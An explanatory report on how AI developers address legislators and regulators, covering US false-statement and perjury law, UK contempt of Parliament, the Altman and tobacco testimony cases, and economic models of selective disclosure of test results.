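# Candor duties in AI developers' testimony and submissions to legislators and regulators

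## How AI developers speak to legislators and regulators

Much of what governments know about artificial intelligence systems comes from the companies that build them. Executives testify before legislative committees, and policy staff write letters on draft laws, answer questions from individual lawmakers and brief officials privately. A duty of candor in this setting would require a company to tell an official the facts it has that bear on the official's decision, including those that count against the company's own position. The ordinary duty is only not to lie. If a company owes a lawmaker more than that, it has a heightened duty, one that is stricter because of who is listening and why.

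Candor matters partly because officials often cannot check what developers tell them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), test their models before release and may never share the results outside the company. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, quotes Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who thinks that governments "often don't know what questions to ask or problems to solve". Chilukuri says industry has distinct knowledge of several subjects, including AI's emerging capabilities and risks and how well tests of it work. Universities can fill part of the gap, but Asu Ozdaglar, who heads MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, said in 2024 that access to computing power was the one thing industry had and academia struggled to get, according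 to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*.

Washington lobbying firms took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, which added up the firms' disclosure reports. The total leaves out what companies spend on their own lobbyists, and it may include fees for other work, because a firm that lobbies on several issues for one client need not split the bill. *Generative Influence*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, or 26% of the total, reported working on AI in 2025, up from 11% in 2022. Most of these lobbyists also handle other subjects. Among the big technology companies, Meta spent the most on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million across all subjects, according to Gold (2026) in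 *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

### Lies, half-truths and candor

In a hypothetical case, a developer called Northmere is about to release a model, and its staff have tested whether the model will help an intruder break into the computers that run a water utility. The model refused all 200 plainly worded requests, but it gave working help in 30 of 100 attempts when staff disguised the requests as homework. A senator who is deciding whether to back a bill on outside testing asks Northmere's chief executive whether the model could assist such an attack.

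The 30 successes are a **material fact**, meaning a fact that could affect the official's decision. They are material even though the senator might hear the number and still oppose the bill, perhaps because outside testing looks slow or costly. The brand of software Northmere used to log its tests is not material, since no sensible vote could depend on it.

A **lie** is a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants others to believe. If the chief executive had read the second-round results, saying "Our tests have never shown that" would be a lie. If nobody had told the chief executive about those results, the statement would be false but not a lie, even though the company had the information.

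Suppose the answer is instead, "We made 200 such requests and the model refused every one." That is accurate, but the senator will come away thinking that the model cannot be talked into helping, which Northmere knows is wrong. This is a **half-truth**, a true statement that creates a false belief because of what it leaves out.

**Selective emphasis** means choosing which true facts to stress and which to omit to favour one conclusion. The chief executive might concede in half a sentence that disguised requests sometimes get through, then spend four minutes on the 200 refusals, the size of the safety team and the utilities that use the model to find their own weak points. The senator would then believe nothing false about the tests but would misjudge how much each fact matters. There is no sharp line between selective emphasis and a half-truth, but if the chief executive omits the concession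 and the senator infers from the rest that the tests came out clean, the answer is a half-truth.

Candor would mean giving the senator both results, even if the question as worded called only for the first. It would not commit Northmere to supporting the bill. The chief executive could still argue that real attackers would get little from the model's help, or that the company has since fixed the problem. Candor also would not require disclosing the wording of the disguised requests, which would help an intruder more than it would help the senator.

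### Six channels

Northmere could answer the senator by several routes, and the route affects how easily anyone could catch an omission. The table shows how each route usually works in the United States.

| Channel | Who sees the statement | Sworn? | Published? | Can anyone challenge it on the spot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing testimony | Committee, press, public | Rarely at hearings on legislation | Yes, unless the hearing is closed | Yes, committee members |
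| Written answers after a hearing | The member who asked, committee staff | Not usually | Often, with the hearing record | No |
| Comment letter | Lawmakers and their staff, or an agency | No | Usually by agencies; less regularly by legislatures | No |
| Reply to an inquiry letter | The lawmaker who wrote | No | If the lawmaker or the company releases it | No |
| Private meeting | The people in the room | No | No | Only the officials present |
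| Proxy group | Officials, voters or both | Depends on the setting | Depends on the setting | Seldom with the company there to answer |

**Hearing testimony** is the most exposed way for developers to speak to legislators. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the research arm of the US Congress, describes the Senate's procedure. Witnesses generally file a written statement at least a day ahead, and many committees want it one to three days ahead, so staff can read it and draft questions. At the hearing, witnesses summarize their statements aloud and then take questions. Several committees limit each senator to five minutes per witness until everyone has had a turn, which leaves little time to pursue an evasive answer. The committee then has 21 business days after the hearing to post a transcript or recording.

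Any senator may administer an oath, but most committees seldom ask for one at hearings on legislation. Oaths are more common at investigative and confirmation hearings. A separate federal statute covers some false statements to Congress even when the witness is not under oath. A person invited to testify before a House committee may decline, and the committee must then decide whether to issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

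The choice of other witnesses also matters, because senators are not specialists and another witness may be the only person present who can spot a gap in the testimony. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside an IBM executive and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). But two years later he appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee with executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the computing company CoreWeave (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). House rules partly remedy one-sided panels by letting the minority party obtain a further day of hearings with witnesses of its own choosing.

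**Written answers after a hearing** cover questions that senators ran out of time to ask and figures that the witness did not have to hand. Senators send these questions, which Congress calls questions for the record, and the company replies in writing. The committee may print the replies with the rest of the hearing. A written answer can be far more exact than a spoken one because the company has time to look things up. The company also has time to have lawyers review each sentence, and a senator who notices that a reply evades the question can only write again.

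A **comment letter** is a written submission for or against a bill, or in reply to an agency's request for views. Federal agencies generally post the comments they receive, so rivals, academics and campaigners can read a developer's letter and file a rebuttal. Practice in legislatures varies more. A letter to a committee may appear in a public file, be published by the company, or circulate only among the people working on the bill. The author chooses the subject and length and can make the case without interruption. Companies also publish proposals without a specific request, as Altman did in April 2026 with a blueprint for how government should regulate AI.

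An **inquiry letter** is a set of written questions that a lawmaker or group of lawmakers sends to a company, usually with a deadline for answers. Lawmakers often release these letters to the press the same day, so the questions may be better known than the replies. An individual member's letter has no legal force, so the company can answer fully, answer only some questions, send a general statement about its commitment to safety, or not reply. Compelling an answer normally requires a committee subpoena.

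**Private meetings** leave the least record. ABC News described AI industry lobbyists using slides and briefing papers to explain the technology to lawmakers and their staff. Craig Albright of The Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, called this teaching "the primary thing that we do". Advocates of stricter rules do the same. Varun Krovi, then a lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said such sessions build trust because "you are not asking them to support X bill or oppose Y bill". Officials can question anything on the slides, but critics who would know what to ask are usually absent.

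Federal law requires registered lobbyists to report each quarter which subjects they worked on and which institutions they contacted, but not what they said. Anthropic's report for the second quarter of 2026 covered export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, and disclosed meetings with lawmakers in both chambers of Congress and with White House officials, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Some paid advice is not reported at all. Bloomberg Government gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence company that works with a lobbying firm on how to present its views on AI. Because the firm is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, the fees do not appear in any filing.

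A **proxy group** is a trade association, coalition or political committee that argues for a company's interests under another name. Trade associations are the most familiar kind. They testify, write letters and hold meetings as a company would. Their membership lists are often public, but a statement on behalf of dozens of members is hard to attribute to any one of them. If an association doesn't know what a member's internal tests have shown, it can also make a claim in good faith that the member could not.

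The newer kind is electoral. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* describes two rival networks. One, Leading the Future, wants national rather than state rules and gets most of its money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other is Public First. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, which opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Meta funds its own super PACs. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave over $180 million to such groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The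 center, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, includes in that total "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing their donors.

Advertisements from these groups address voters, but lawmakers watch them too. Molly White, a researcher critical of the industry, told Michigan Public that a major purpose was to send a message to other candidates who might take a position on AI rules. The groups also take part in policy debate directly. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI contributed to an article in which Chalfant collected views on how far industry should shape regulation. The article included the group's affiliation with Leading the Future, which readers would otherwise have had to look up.

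### The bills and laws

Most of what developers have said to American officials about safety rules concerns state bills, because Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. There are, however, at least 99 bills relating to AI in the current Congress, according to a count cited in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the watchdog group POGO, which also notes that some companies favour more oversight.

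**SB 1047** was a 2024 California bill on the largest AI models, those that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care against catastrophes such as mass casualties. Several developers wrote letters about it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

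SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, relies more on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employee whistleblowers and bans certain false or misleading statements about risk.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. State assembly member Alex Bores co-sponsored it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025.

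A federal law on the same subject could preempt, or override, both state laws. In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the provision was dropped from the tax-and-spending bill at the last minute. In December, President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with the administration's policy, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* recounts. Unlike an act of Congress, such an order cannot override state laws by itself.

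The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, sets strict conditions for uses it classes as high-risk, and places separate duties on companies that supply general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, which enforces these duties through its AI Office, can require a developer to hand over documents and information about a model.

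## False statements and literally true answers under the law

American law does not require a company to tell a legislator everything relevant to a bill. Two federal criminal statutes set the minimum by prohibiting false statements to the government and perjury, which is lying under oath. Northmere's chief executive could seriously mislead the senator without breaking either statute.

### The false statements statute

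*18 U.S. Code § 1001* (section 1001) makes it a crime to lie to any branch of the federal government about a matter within that branch's jurisdiction, or to hide a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". It covers both written and spoken statements, even if they are not made under oath. Most offences carry up to five years in prison. Courts have convicted companies as well as people. A company can be fined $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the offence, whichever is greater, according to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024).

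To convict someone of making a false statement, a prosecutor must show that the statement was untrue and that the speaker knew it. If a question is too ambiguous to have a clear meaning, the answer cannot support a conviction.

The falsehood must also be material. Courts ask whether it had a "natural tendency to influence" the body that received it, or could have influenced it. A falsehood can be material even if nobody believed it. A false answer about Northmere's results would still be material if the senator had already seen a leaked copy of them.

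The prosecutor must then prove that the speaker acted knowingly and willfully, which generally means intending to deceive and knowing the conduct was unlawful. Deliberately avoiding the truth counts as knowing it, so a chief executive who denied the 30 successes after telling staff to keep them out of the briefing papers might be guilty. Correcting the record later is not a defence on its own, although a quick correction can make materiality harder to prove.

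Jurisdiction is rarely a problem for statements to a federal agency, because it extends to any matter on which the agency has power to act. It would normally cover false test figures in a comment letter to the Commerce Department about a proposed rule.

Section 1001 applies more narrowly to Congress, covering only two kinds of matter. The first is administrative business, such as claims for payment, purchasing, personnel and legally required filings. The second is an "investigation or review" that a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress conducts under its own authority and within the rules of its chamber.

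This limit dates from 1996. The Supreme Court had ruled a year earlier that a court was not a "department" or "agency" under the old wording, and several lower courts took the ruling to exclude Congress as well. Congress then amended the law to cover itself again, but left out most of its lawmaking work. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1996 Amendments to 18 U.S.C. § 1001*, an archived guide for prosecutors, describes this as a "legislative function exception", meant partly to protect the "free flow of constituent submissions". Few people would want a voter to risk prison for exaggerating in a letter to a senator, but the exception applies equally to a company with a staff of lobbyists.

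A developer's letter for or against a federal bill therefore probably falls outside section 1001, unless a committee asked for it as part of an investigation. A reply to an inquiry letter that one senator sent without a committee's authority probably falls outside it too. The section is even less likely to cover letters to California legislators about a state bill. Some courts have applied it to false statements made to state and local bodies, but those cases involved federal money or regulation.

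It is less clear whether section 1001 covers testimony at congressional hearings. The Congressional Research Service includes hearings in its summary of what the section covers, but the statute requires a hearing to be part of an investigation or review. A hearing into whether a developer hid a security breach would clearly qualify. A hearing at which witnesses comment on a draft licensing bill looks like ordinary lawmaking, and many hearings mix the two. A prosecutor could call almost any of them a "review" of the industry. The defence would answer that this reading leaves the 1996 exception covering little beyond correspondence. For a hearing on the text of a bill, the defence has the better argument, because a criminal law has to give people fair warning of what it forbids.

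### Sworn answers

The general perjury statute has no exception for lawmaking. It applies to a witness who takes a lawful oath and then willfully states something material that the witness does not believe. Since most committees seldom swear in witnesses on legislation, the statute often does not apply. Prosecutors also use it sparingly. *Perjury by Omission*, an article from American University's law school, describes perjury as a charge "often threatened but rarely used". Prosecutors have almost never used the statute against companies, so the risk falls on the individual witness.

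The leading case on misleading but accurate testimony arose from the bankruptcy of a company owned by Samuel Bronston, a film producer. In 1966, while the company was trying to reach terms with its creditors, a lawyer for one of them asked Bronston under oath whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. He said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had, and Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." Both answers were true, but Bronston had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and moved more than $180,000 through it. A jury convicted him of perjury.

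In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed Bronston's perjury conviction. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that the statute punishes witnesses for stating something they do not believe, and Bronston had only implied such a thing. The lawyer should have noticed that the reply did not answer the question and asked again. Burger also worried that honest witnesses, who often give unresponsive answers under pressure, might refuse to testify if a jury could convict them for what it guessed they had meant to suggest.

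The ruling does not protect every misleading answer. The trial judge had given the jury the example of someone who enters a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, says five. Burger doubted that this answer was even technically true, because an answer's truth depends on the question. If the senator asked Northmere how many disguised requests had worked, "ten" would be false. Northmere's half-truth about the 200 refusals is accurate but does not quite answer the question, so a perjury charge over it would probably fail. Lower courts have been wary of extending *Bronston*, however, and some ambiguity in a question does not excuse a false answer.

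Burger's remedy, a sharper follow-up question, works less well in Congress than in a bankruptcy hearing. The creditor's lawyer knew that Bronston's company had used foreign banks and could have asked directly about personal accounts. A senator who has five minutes and doesn't know about a second round of tests has no reason to ask about it. Burger noted that the law of fraud is stricter about misleading selections of true statements, because there the speaker usually chooses and arranges them. That description fits an opening statement or a comment letter much better than an answer under cross-examination. But the perjury statute has no separate rule for prepared statements, and comment letters are normally unsworn.

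### Silence and the duty to disclose

Section 1001 covers concealment as well as lies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Concealment*, another archived note for prosecutors, it covers half-truths "if there is a duty to speak the truth". Courts have been strict about where such a duty comes from.

The main case involved David Safavian, a senior official at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property. In 2002 the lobbyist Jack Abramoff invited him on a golfing trip to Scotland. Safavian asked the agency's ethics office whether he could accept the flight, and wrote that his host had "no business before GSA". He did not mention that he had been helping Abramoff with inquiries about two properties the agency controlled. A jury found that Safavian had concealed this help from the ethics officer and an investigator.

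In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), the federal appeals court in Washington reversed those convictions in an opinion by Judge Randolph. Prosecutors had argued that anyone who starts talking to the government, whether to seek something or to answer questions, must disclose all the relevant facts, which would have come close to a general duty of candor. Randolph pointed out that lawyers routinely tell clients to answer truthfully and volunteer nothing. Earlier concealment cases had relied on a statute, regulation or form that required "specific information", and without one a defendant would have no fair notice of what to reveal. In a passage quoted in JURIST's *Federal court overturns obstruction conviction of former White House official* (2008), the court said people did not have to choose between "saying everything and saying nothing".

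The D.C. Circuit also reversed a conviction for an allegedly false statement in Safavian's letter to a Senate committee investigating Abramoff. A second jury then convicted Safavian on four counts, and the court affirmed those convictions in 2011. The rule on concealment still stands, and other federal appeals courts also require a legal duty to disclose.

Courts can more easily find a duty to disclose when an agency is deciding whether a law applies to the person answering. The Justice Department unit that decides who must register as an agent of a foreign government questioned Gregory Craig, a former White House counsel, about his statements to the press on a report his firm had written for Ukraine. In *USA vs Gregory Craig*, the trial court distinguished Safavian's case, partly because Craig had answered in order to persuade the unit that he need not register. A jury acquitted him, so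 the appeals court never had to reconcile the two rulings. Law Journal Newsletters' *Less Isn't Always More* (2019) advised companies to check voluntary submissions for missing facts that the law might require them to include.

A developer trying to convince the Commerce Department that an export rule does not cover its model would be in a position somewhat like Craig's. A developer lobbying on a bill usually would not be, because nobody is deciding its obligations under an existing law. Congress has not passed a general law requiring developers to report their test results, so Northmere could probably leave out the 30 successes without committing the federal crime of concealment.

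### Contempt of the UK Parliament

British law is broader. Contempt of Parliament is any act or omission that obstructs either House, or its members, in their work. The House of Commons treats deliberately misleading one of its committees as a contempt, even if the witness is not under oath, and MPs decide whether a witness has done so. In the United States, prosecutions for contempt of Congress are usually for refusing to testify or hand over documents.

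In 2016 the Commons Committee of Privileges found that Colin Myler, a former editor of the *News of the World*, and Tom Crone, the newspaper's former legal manager, had misled a committee about their knowledge of phone hacking by other employees. The Privileges Committee asked whether each allegation was "significantly more likely than not" to be true, a lower standard than the criminal one. It did not make the same finding against Les Hinton, a former executive of the parent company.

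Contempt can also cover omissions. In 2023 the same committee concluded that Boris Johnson had deliberately misled the Commons, partly by failing to tell MPs what he knew about gatherings that broke pandemic rules. Johnson rejected the finding. Because ministers have a recognised duty to give Parliament accurate information, his case is weaker evidence of how MPs would treat an omission by an outside company.

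The literal-truth defence from *Bronston* would not protect a witness from a finding of contempt of Parliament, because MPs can consider the impression the witness meant to leave. The penalties are much weaker than those for perjury. The Commons formally admonished Myler and Crone, but it has not fined anyone since the seventeenth century or imprisoned anyone since the nineteenth. Politics also has more room to influence the outcome, because the MPs judging a witness may oppose that witness on the policy in question.

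### Altman's answer about equity

One exchange in Sam Altman's May 2023 Senate testimony raises most of these legal questions. The Judiciary subcommittee swore in its witnesses, following the full committee's custom. Altman proposed a new agency to license powerful AI models. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to run such a scheme, Altman said he loved his current job.

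Kennedy then asked, "You make a lot of money, do you?" Altman replied, "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy said, "Really?" and Altman said, "Yes." These quotes are from the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Kennedy told Altman he needed a lawyer or an agent, and Altman said he was doing the job because he loved it.

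The answer came up again on 12 May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and others. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, alleges that they betrayed its charitable purpose. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman confirmed in court that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he ran when he co-founded OpenAI. He has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake.

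Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, accused Altman of failing to disclose the interest to the Senate. According to AIChief's *Sam Altman*, a rewrite of a TechCrunch report, Altman acknowledged being a limited partner in a Y Combinator fund, meaning an investor with no part in running it. "I didn't mention it in that testimony," he said, adding that people understood what it meant to be a "passive owner of many venture funds". Molo asked whether Altman had thought Kennedy was a very sophisticated investor. Tech Brew reported that Altman's lawyers later filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during the cross-examination.

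For a perjury charge, the oath would be easy to prove, and materiality would not be difficult either. Altman was recommending rules for his own industry, and a senator might reasonably give more weight to advice from someone with no money at stake. The size of his indirect interest could affect how much this mattered, but the test is only whether the statement could have influenced the subcommittee.

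The main obstacle is proving that the answer was false. It was true if "equity" means shares that Altman held himself, but false if the word includes any ownership through a fund, which is probably how many listeners understood it. Altman volunteered the sentence on equity when Kennedy asked about making money.

*Bronston* helps Altman only partly. Kennedy could have asked whether he had any financial interest in OpenAI, direct or indirect, which would have settled the matter. But Bronston's reply visibly changed the subject from himself to his company, which gave the lawyer a reason to press on, whereas "I have no equity in OpenAI" sounds complete, and Altman confirmed it when Kennedy expressed surprise. A prosecutor would still have to prove that Altman believed the statement was false when he made it. His explanation at trial, that people know what passive fund ownership involves, is consistent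 with having used "equity" in its narrow sense.

A false statement charge under section 1001 would face the same dispute about the word, and jurisdiction would also be uncertain. The hearing's title, "Oversight of A.I.", suggests a review, but the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, introduced it as the first of a series "intended to write the rules of AI", which sounds like legislation. A concealment charge looks weaker still, because under *Safavian* the prosecutor would have to identify a specific rule requiring Altman to disclose his fund holdings to the subcommittee.

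A criminal case would therefore probably fail on the known facts, but the answer fits the definition of a half-truth if it left Kennedy believing that Altman had no financial interest in OpenAI at all. Candor would have required adding a clause about his interest through Y Combinator. This does not establish that Altman meant to mislead anyone, and the exchange was short and partly joking.

A separate House inquiry concerns Altman's finances. On 8 May 2026, four days before Altman took the stand, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to him about possible conflicts of interest when nonprofits invest in startups. It asked for a briefing and for documents on OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies going back to 2015. The committee did not mention the 2023 testimony in its letter. Ten state attorneys general also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinize OpenAI's documents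 before an expected stock offering. Altman has rejected the claims against him and said in court that he recused himself from key discussions with companies in which he had invested, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

In its letter to OpenAI, the House committee describes its work as an investigation and cites the House rule that authorises it. A knowingly false reply on a material point would therefore fall much more clearly within section 1001 than Altman's answer to Kennedy.

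### The tobacco executives

The best-known testimony of this kind came from the heads of seven American tobacco companies, who appeared under oath before a House subcommittee on 14 April 1994. Representative Ron Wyden asked each of them whether he believed nicotine was not addictive. "I believe nicotine is not addictive, yes," said William Campbell of Philip Morris, and most of the others said nearly the same. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds answered that cigarettes did not meet the classic definition of addiction because they did not cause intoxication.

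The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1988 that nicotine was addictive. Within weeks of the hearing, newspapers reported on leaked papers from Brown & Williamson, one of the seven companies. Its general counsel had written in 1963 that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In December 1994 Representative Martin Meehan sent the Justice Department a memorandum asking it to investigate the executives, and the department looked into possible perjury.

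Wyden had asked the executives what they believed, which made a conviction difficult. Prosecutors would have had to prove that each man privately thought nicotine was addictive. A company lawyer's memo from three decades earlier was strong evidence of what the company had known, but much weaker evidence of what its chief executive believed in 1994. The executives could also argue, as Johnston had, about what "addictive" meant. If Wyden had asked whether any company scientist or lawyer had ever concluded in writing that nicotine was addictive, a false denial would have been easier to check against the company's files.

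The Justice Department ended its criminal investigation in 1999 without charging any of the seven. That September it sued the major cigarette companies under civil racketeering law, where it could rely on decades of internal documents and public statements. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had denied nicotine was addictive while knowing that it was, and an appeals court largely upheld the decision in 2009.

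## Selective emphasis and how it moves an official's judgement

A developer can stay well within the criminal law and still change an official's mind by choosing which true results to report. Economists have modelled this kind of choice since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers and buyers. Their methods make it possible to calculate how much an omission can change the judgement of a listener who hears nothing false.

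### Ten tests and four alarms

Suppose Northmere has built a new model, and the senator thinks there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. Each of Northmere's tests raises an alarm 50% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. Northmere runs ten tests and gets four alarms.

The senator can combine these figures with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The sums are easiest in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each test result multiplies the odds by the chance of that result if the model is dangerous, divided by its chance if the model is safe. An alarm therefore multiplies them by 0.5/0.1, or 5. A clean result multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. With all ten results in hand, the senator gets:

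0.25 × 5⁴ × (0.5/0.9)⁶ = 0.25 × 625 × 0.0294 ≈ 4.6

Odds of 4.6 to 1 are a probability of 4.6/5.6, or about 82%.

Now suppose Northmere writes only that six tests found no sign of danger, which is true. If the senator assumes that the company ran six tests, the four alarms drop out of the sum:

0.25 × (0.5/0.9)⁶ = 0.25 × 0.0294 ≈ 0.0074

The estimate falls to about 0.7%. A senator who ought to be alarmed is now almost certain that the model is safe.

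A warier senator might know that Northmere reports only clean results, but not how many tests it ran. Suppose the senator thinks it equally likely that Northmere ran six tests or ten. A report of six clean results could then mean either that all six tests came out clean or that exactly six of ten did. There are 210 ways for exactly six of ten tests to come out clean.

| How six clean results could arise | Chance if the model is dangerous | Chance if it is safe |
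|---|---|---|
| Six tests, all clean | 0.5⁶ = 0.0156 | 0.9⁶ = 0.5314 |
| Ten tests, exactly six clean | 210 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.2051 | 210 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴ = 0.0112 |
| Average of the two | 0.1104 | 0.2713 |

The odds are now 0.25 × 0.1104/0.2713, or about 0.10, which is a probability of about 9%. Suspicion has helped the senator much less than one might expect. A safe model passes six tests out of six more than half the time, but it rarely fails as many as four out of ten. Since the senator began by thinking the model was probably safe, the letter is evidence that Northmere ran only six tests. The chance that it ran ten drops from 50% to about 10%, so the senator, despite allowing for cherry-picking, concludes that it probably didn't happen.

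If the senator knows that Northmere ran ten tests and would have reported every clean one, the four missing results must have been alarms. The senator's estimate then goes back to 82%, so Northmere gains nothing by leaving those results out.

The number of tests is therefore a material fact, although by itself it does not show whether the model is dangerous. How to classify the letter also depends on whether the reader knows that number. The letter is a half-truth for a senator who assumes there were six tests, but it is selective emphasis and creates no false belief for one who knows there were ten. A company writing to a whole committee cannot know what each member assumes, but it can avoid the problem by stating the number.

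Other facts about the tests matter for the same reason. If the tests caught a dangerous model only 15% of the time, six clean results out of six would lower the estimate only from 20% to 15%. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Ten versions of the same test might all miss the same weakness, and ten results would then be little more informative than one. Northmere would know whether its tests overlapped in this way, but the senator might not.

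### When scepticism is enough

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable. Milgrom proved that, if the salesman expects this, he does best to disclose everything relevant. Milgrom suggested that the same approach could describe a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator.

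Northmere's tests show why. Suppose a developer must publish all ten results or none, and the senator knows it has them. If the senator at first ignored silence, the senator's estimate for a silent developer would stay at 20%. Developers with no alarms, one or two would publish, because their results would lower the estimate to about 5% or less. Silence would then mean at least three alarms, and the estimate for a silent developer would rise to 77%. A developer with exactly three alarms would now want to publish too, because its results would put the estimate at 34%. Once it did, silence would mean at least four alarms and an estimate of 94%, so even Northmere would do better to publish and accept 82%. The same reasoning applies to developers with five alarms, six and so on. Economists call this process unravelling.

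The argument works only if the listener can trust that each reported fact is true, reporting costs little or nothing, and the listener knows there is something to report. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model could in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested that later work might drop this assumption by making the number of facts uncertain, but did not pursue it. When a lawmaker asks about a developer's internal tests, the condition most likely to fail is that the listener knows there is something to report. If Northmere says nothing about disguised requests, the senator cannot tell whether the results were bad or the company never tested them.

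A senator could respond by assuming the worst. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender who gathers information in secret and has limited ability to misreport it. In equilibrium, the receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered. A senator this sceptical would treat any report of six clean results as six out of ten unless the company showed otherwise. This would work against Northmere, but it would be very unfair to a rival that ran only six tests, passed them all and could not prove it. The senator would put the rival at 82% when its results support 0.7%. Honest developers therefore benefit from a record of tests that outsiders can check.

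Such a record could lead a company to run fewer tests, because it would have to reveal every alarm. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, compares observable testing with hidden testing, where the tester chooses whether to disclose the findings. Under some conditions, hidden testing leaves both the tester and the decision maker better off. So the case for revealing the number of tests is stronger once a company has run them and is using some of the results to persuade an official.

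Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sceptical buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. Suppose Northmere has time to describe only six of its ten tests at a hearing, and describes six clean ones. The senator learns only that at least six were clean. The estimate would be about 9%, even for a senator who knows that there were ten tests and reasons perfectly. If Northmere had run fifty tests, even a dangerous model would almost certainly have passed six of them, so the senator would learn almost nothing and the estimate would stay at about 20%.

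A witness can say "four of our ten tests raised alarms" in a few seconds, so lack of time is a poor excuse for leaving out the totals, even when senators have only five minutes for each witness.

### What listeners do in experiments

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested a version of Milgrom's model on 414 students in New York. A computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Both urns held balls marked A, B, C or D, but A was the most common letter in the red urn and D in the yellow one. One student, the sender, saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show some of those balls to another student, the receiver. The receiver then estimated the chance that the urn was red. Receivers earned more for accurate estimates, and senders earned more for higher ones, whatever the urn's colour.

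The researchers varied how many balls senders had and how many they could show. When senders could show every ball they had, they showed only about two-thirds, usually hiding those with poor letters. When they had ten or fifty balls and could show one or three, they almost always showed as many as allowed, but most chose the balls with the best letters. A rule requiring senders to show a fixed number of balls would have changed little in these cases, because they were already doing so.

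Receivers were more sceptical when senders had more balls to choose from, as the theory predicts, but not sceptical enough. Their estimates were on average about 7 percentage points too high when the sender had a single ball, and about 12 points too high when the sender could pick one ball from ten. Communication was worst when senders showed three balls out of fifty. The correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's estimate was then 0.15, compared with 0.59 when senders had only three balls and could show them all.

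These receivers had advantages that most officials lack. They knew how many balls the sender had and how often each letter appeared in each urn. They also played 30 rounds and saw after each one what the sender had held back, and the main results come from the last 15. But students playing for about $30 have less reason to think hard than a senator with expert staff, and no rival pointed out what a sender had omitted. The experiment is good evidence that people discount selected evidence too little even when they know someone selected it, but the error could be much larger or smaller in a legislature.

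A minority of senders held back their best letters when the urn was yellow, apparently because showing them would have misled the receiver. In the simplest version of the game, with one ball, the researchers put 18% of senders in this group. These senders acted in the spirit of candor to their own disadvantage, and their choices made the evidence more informative than the theory predicted.

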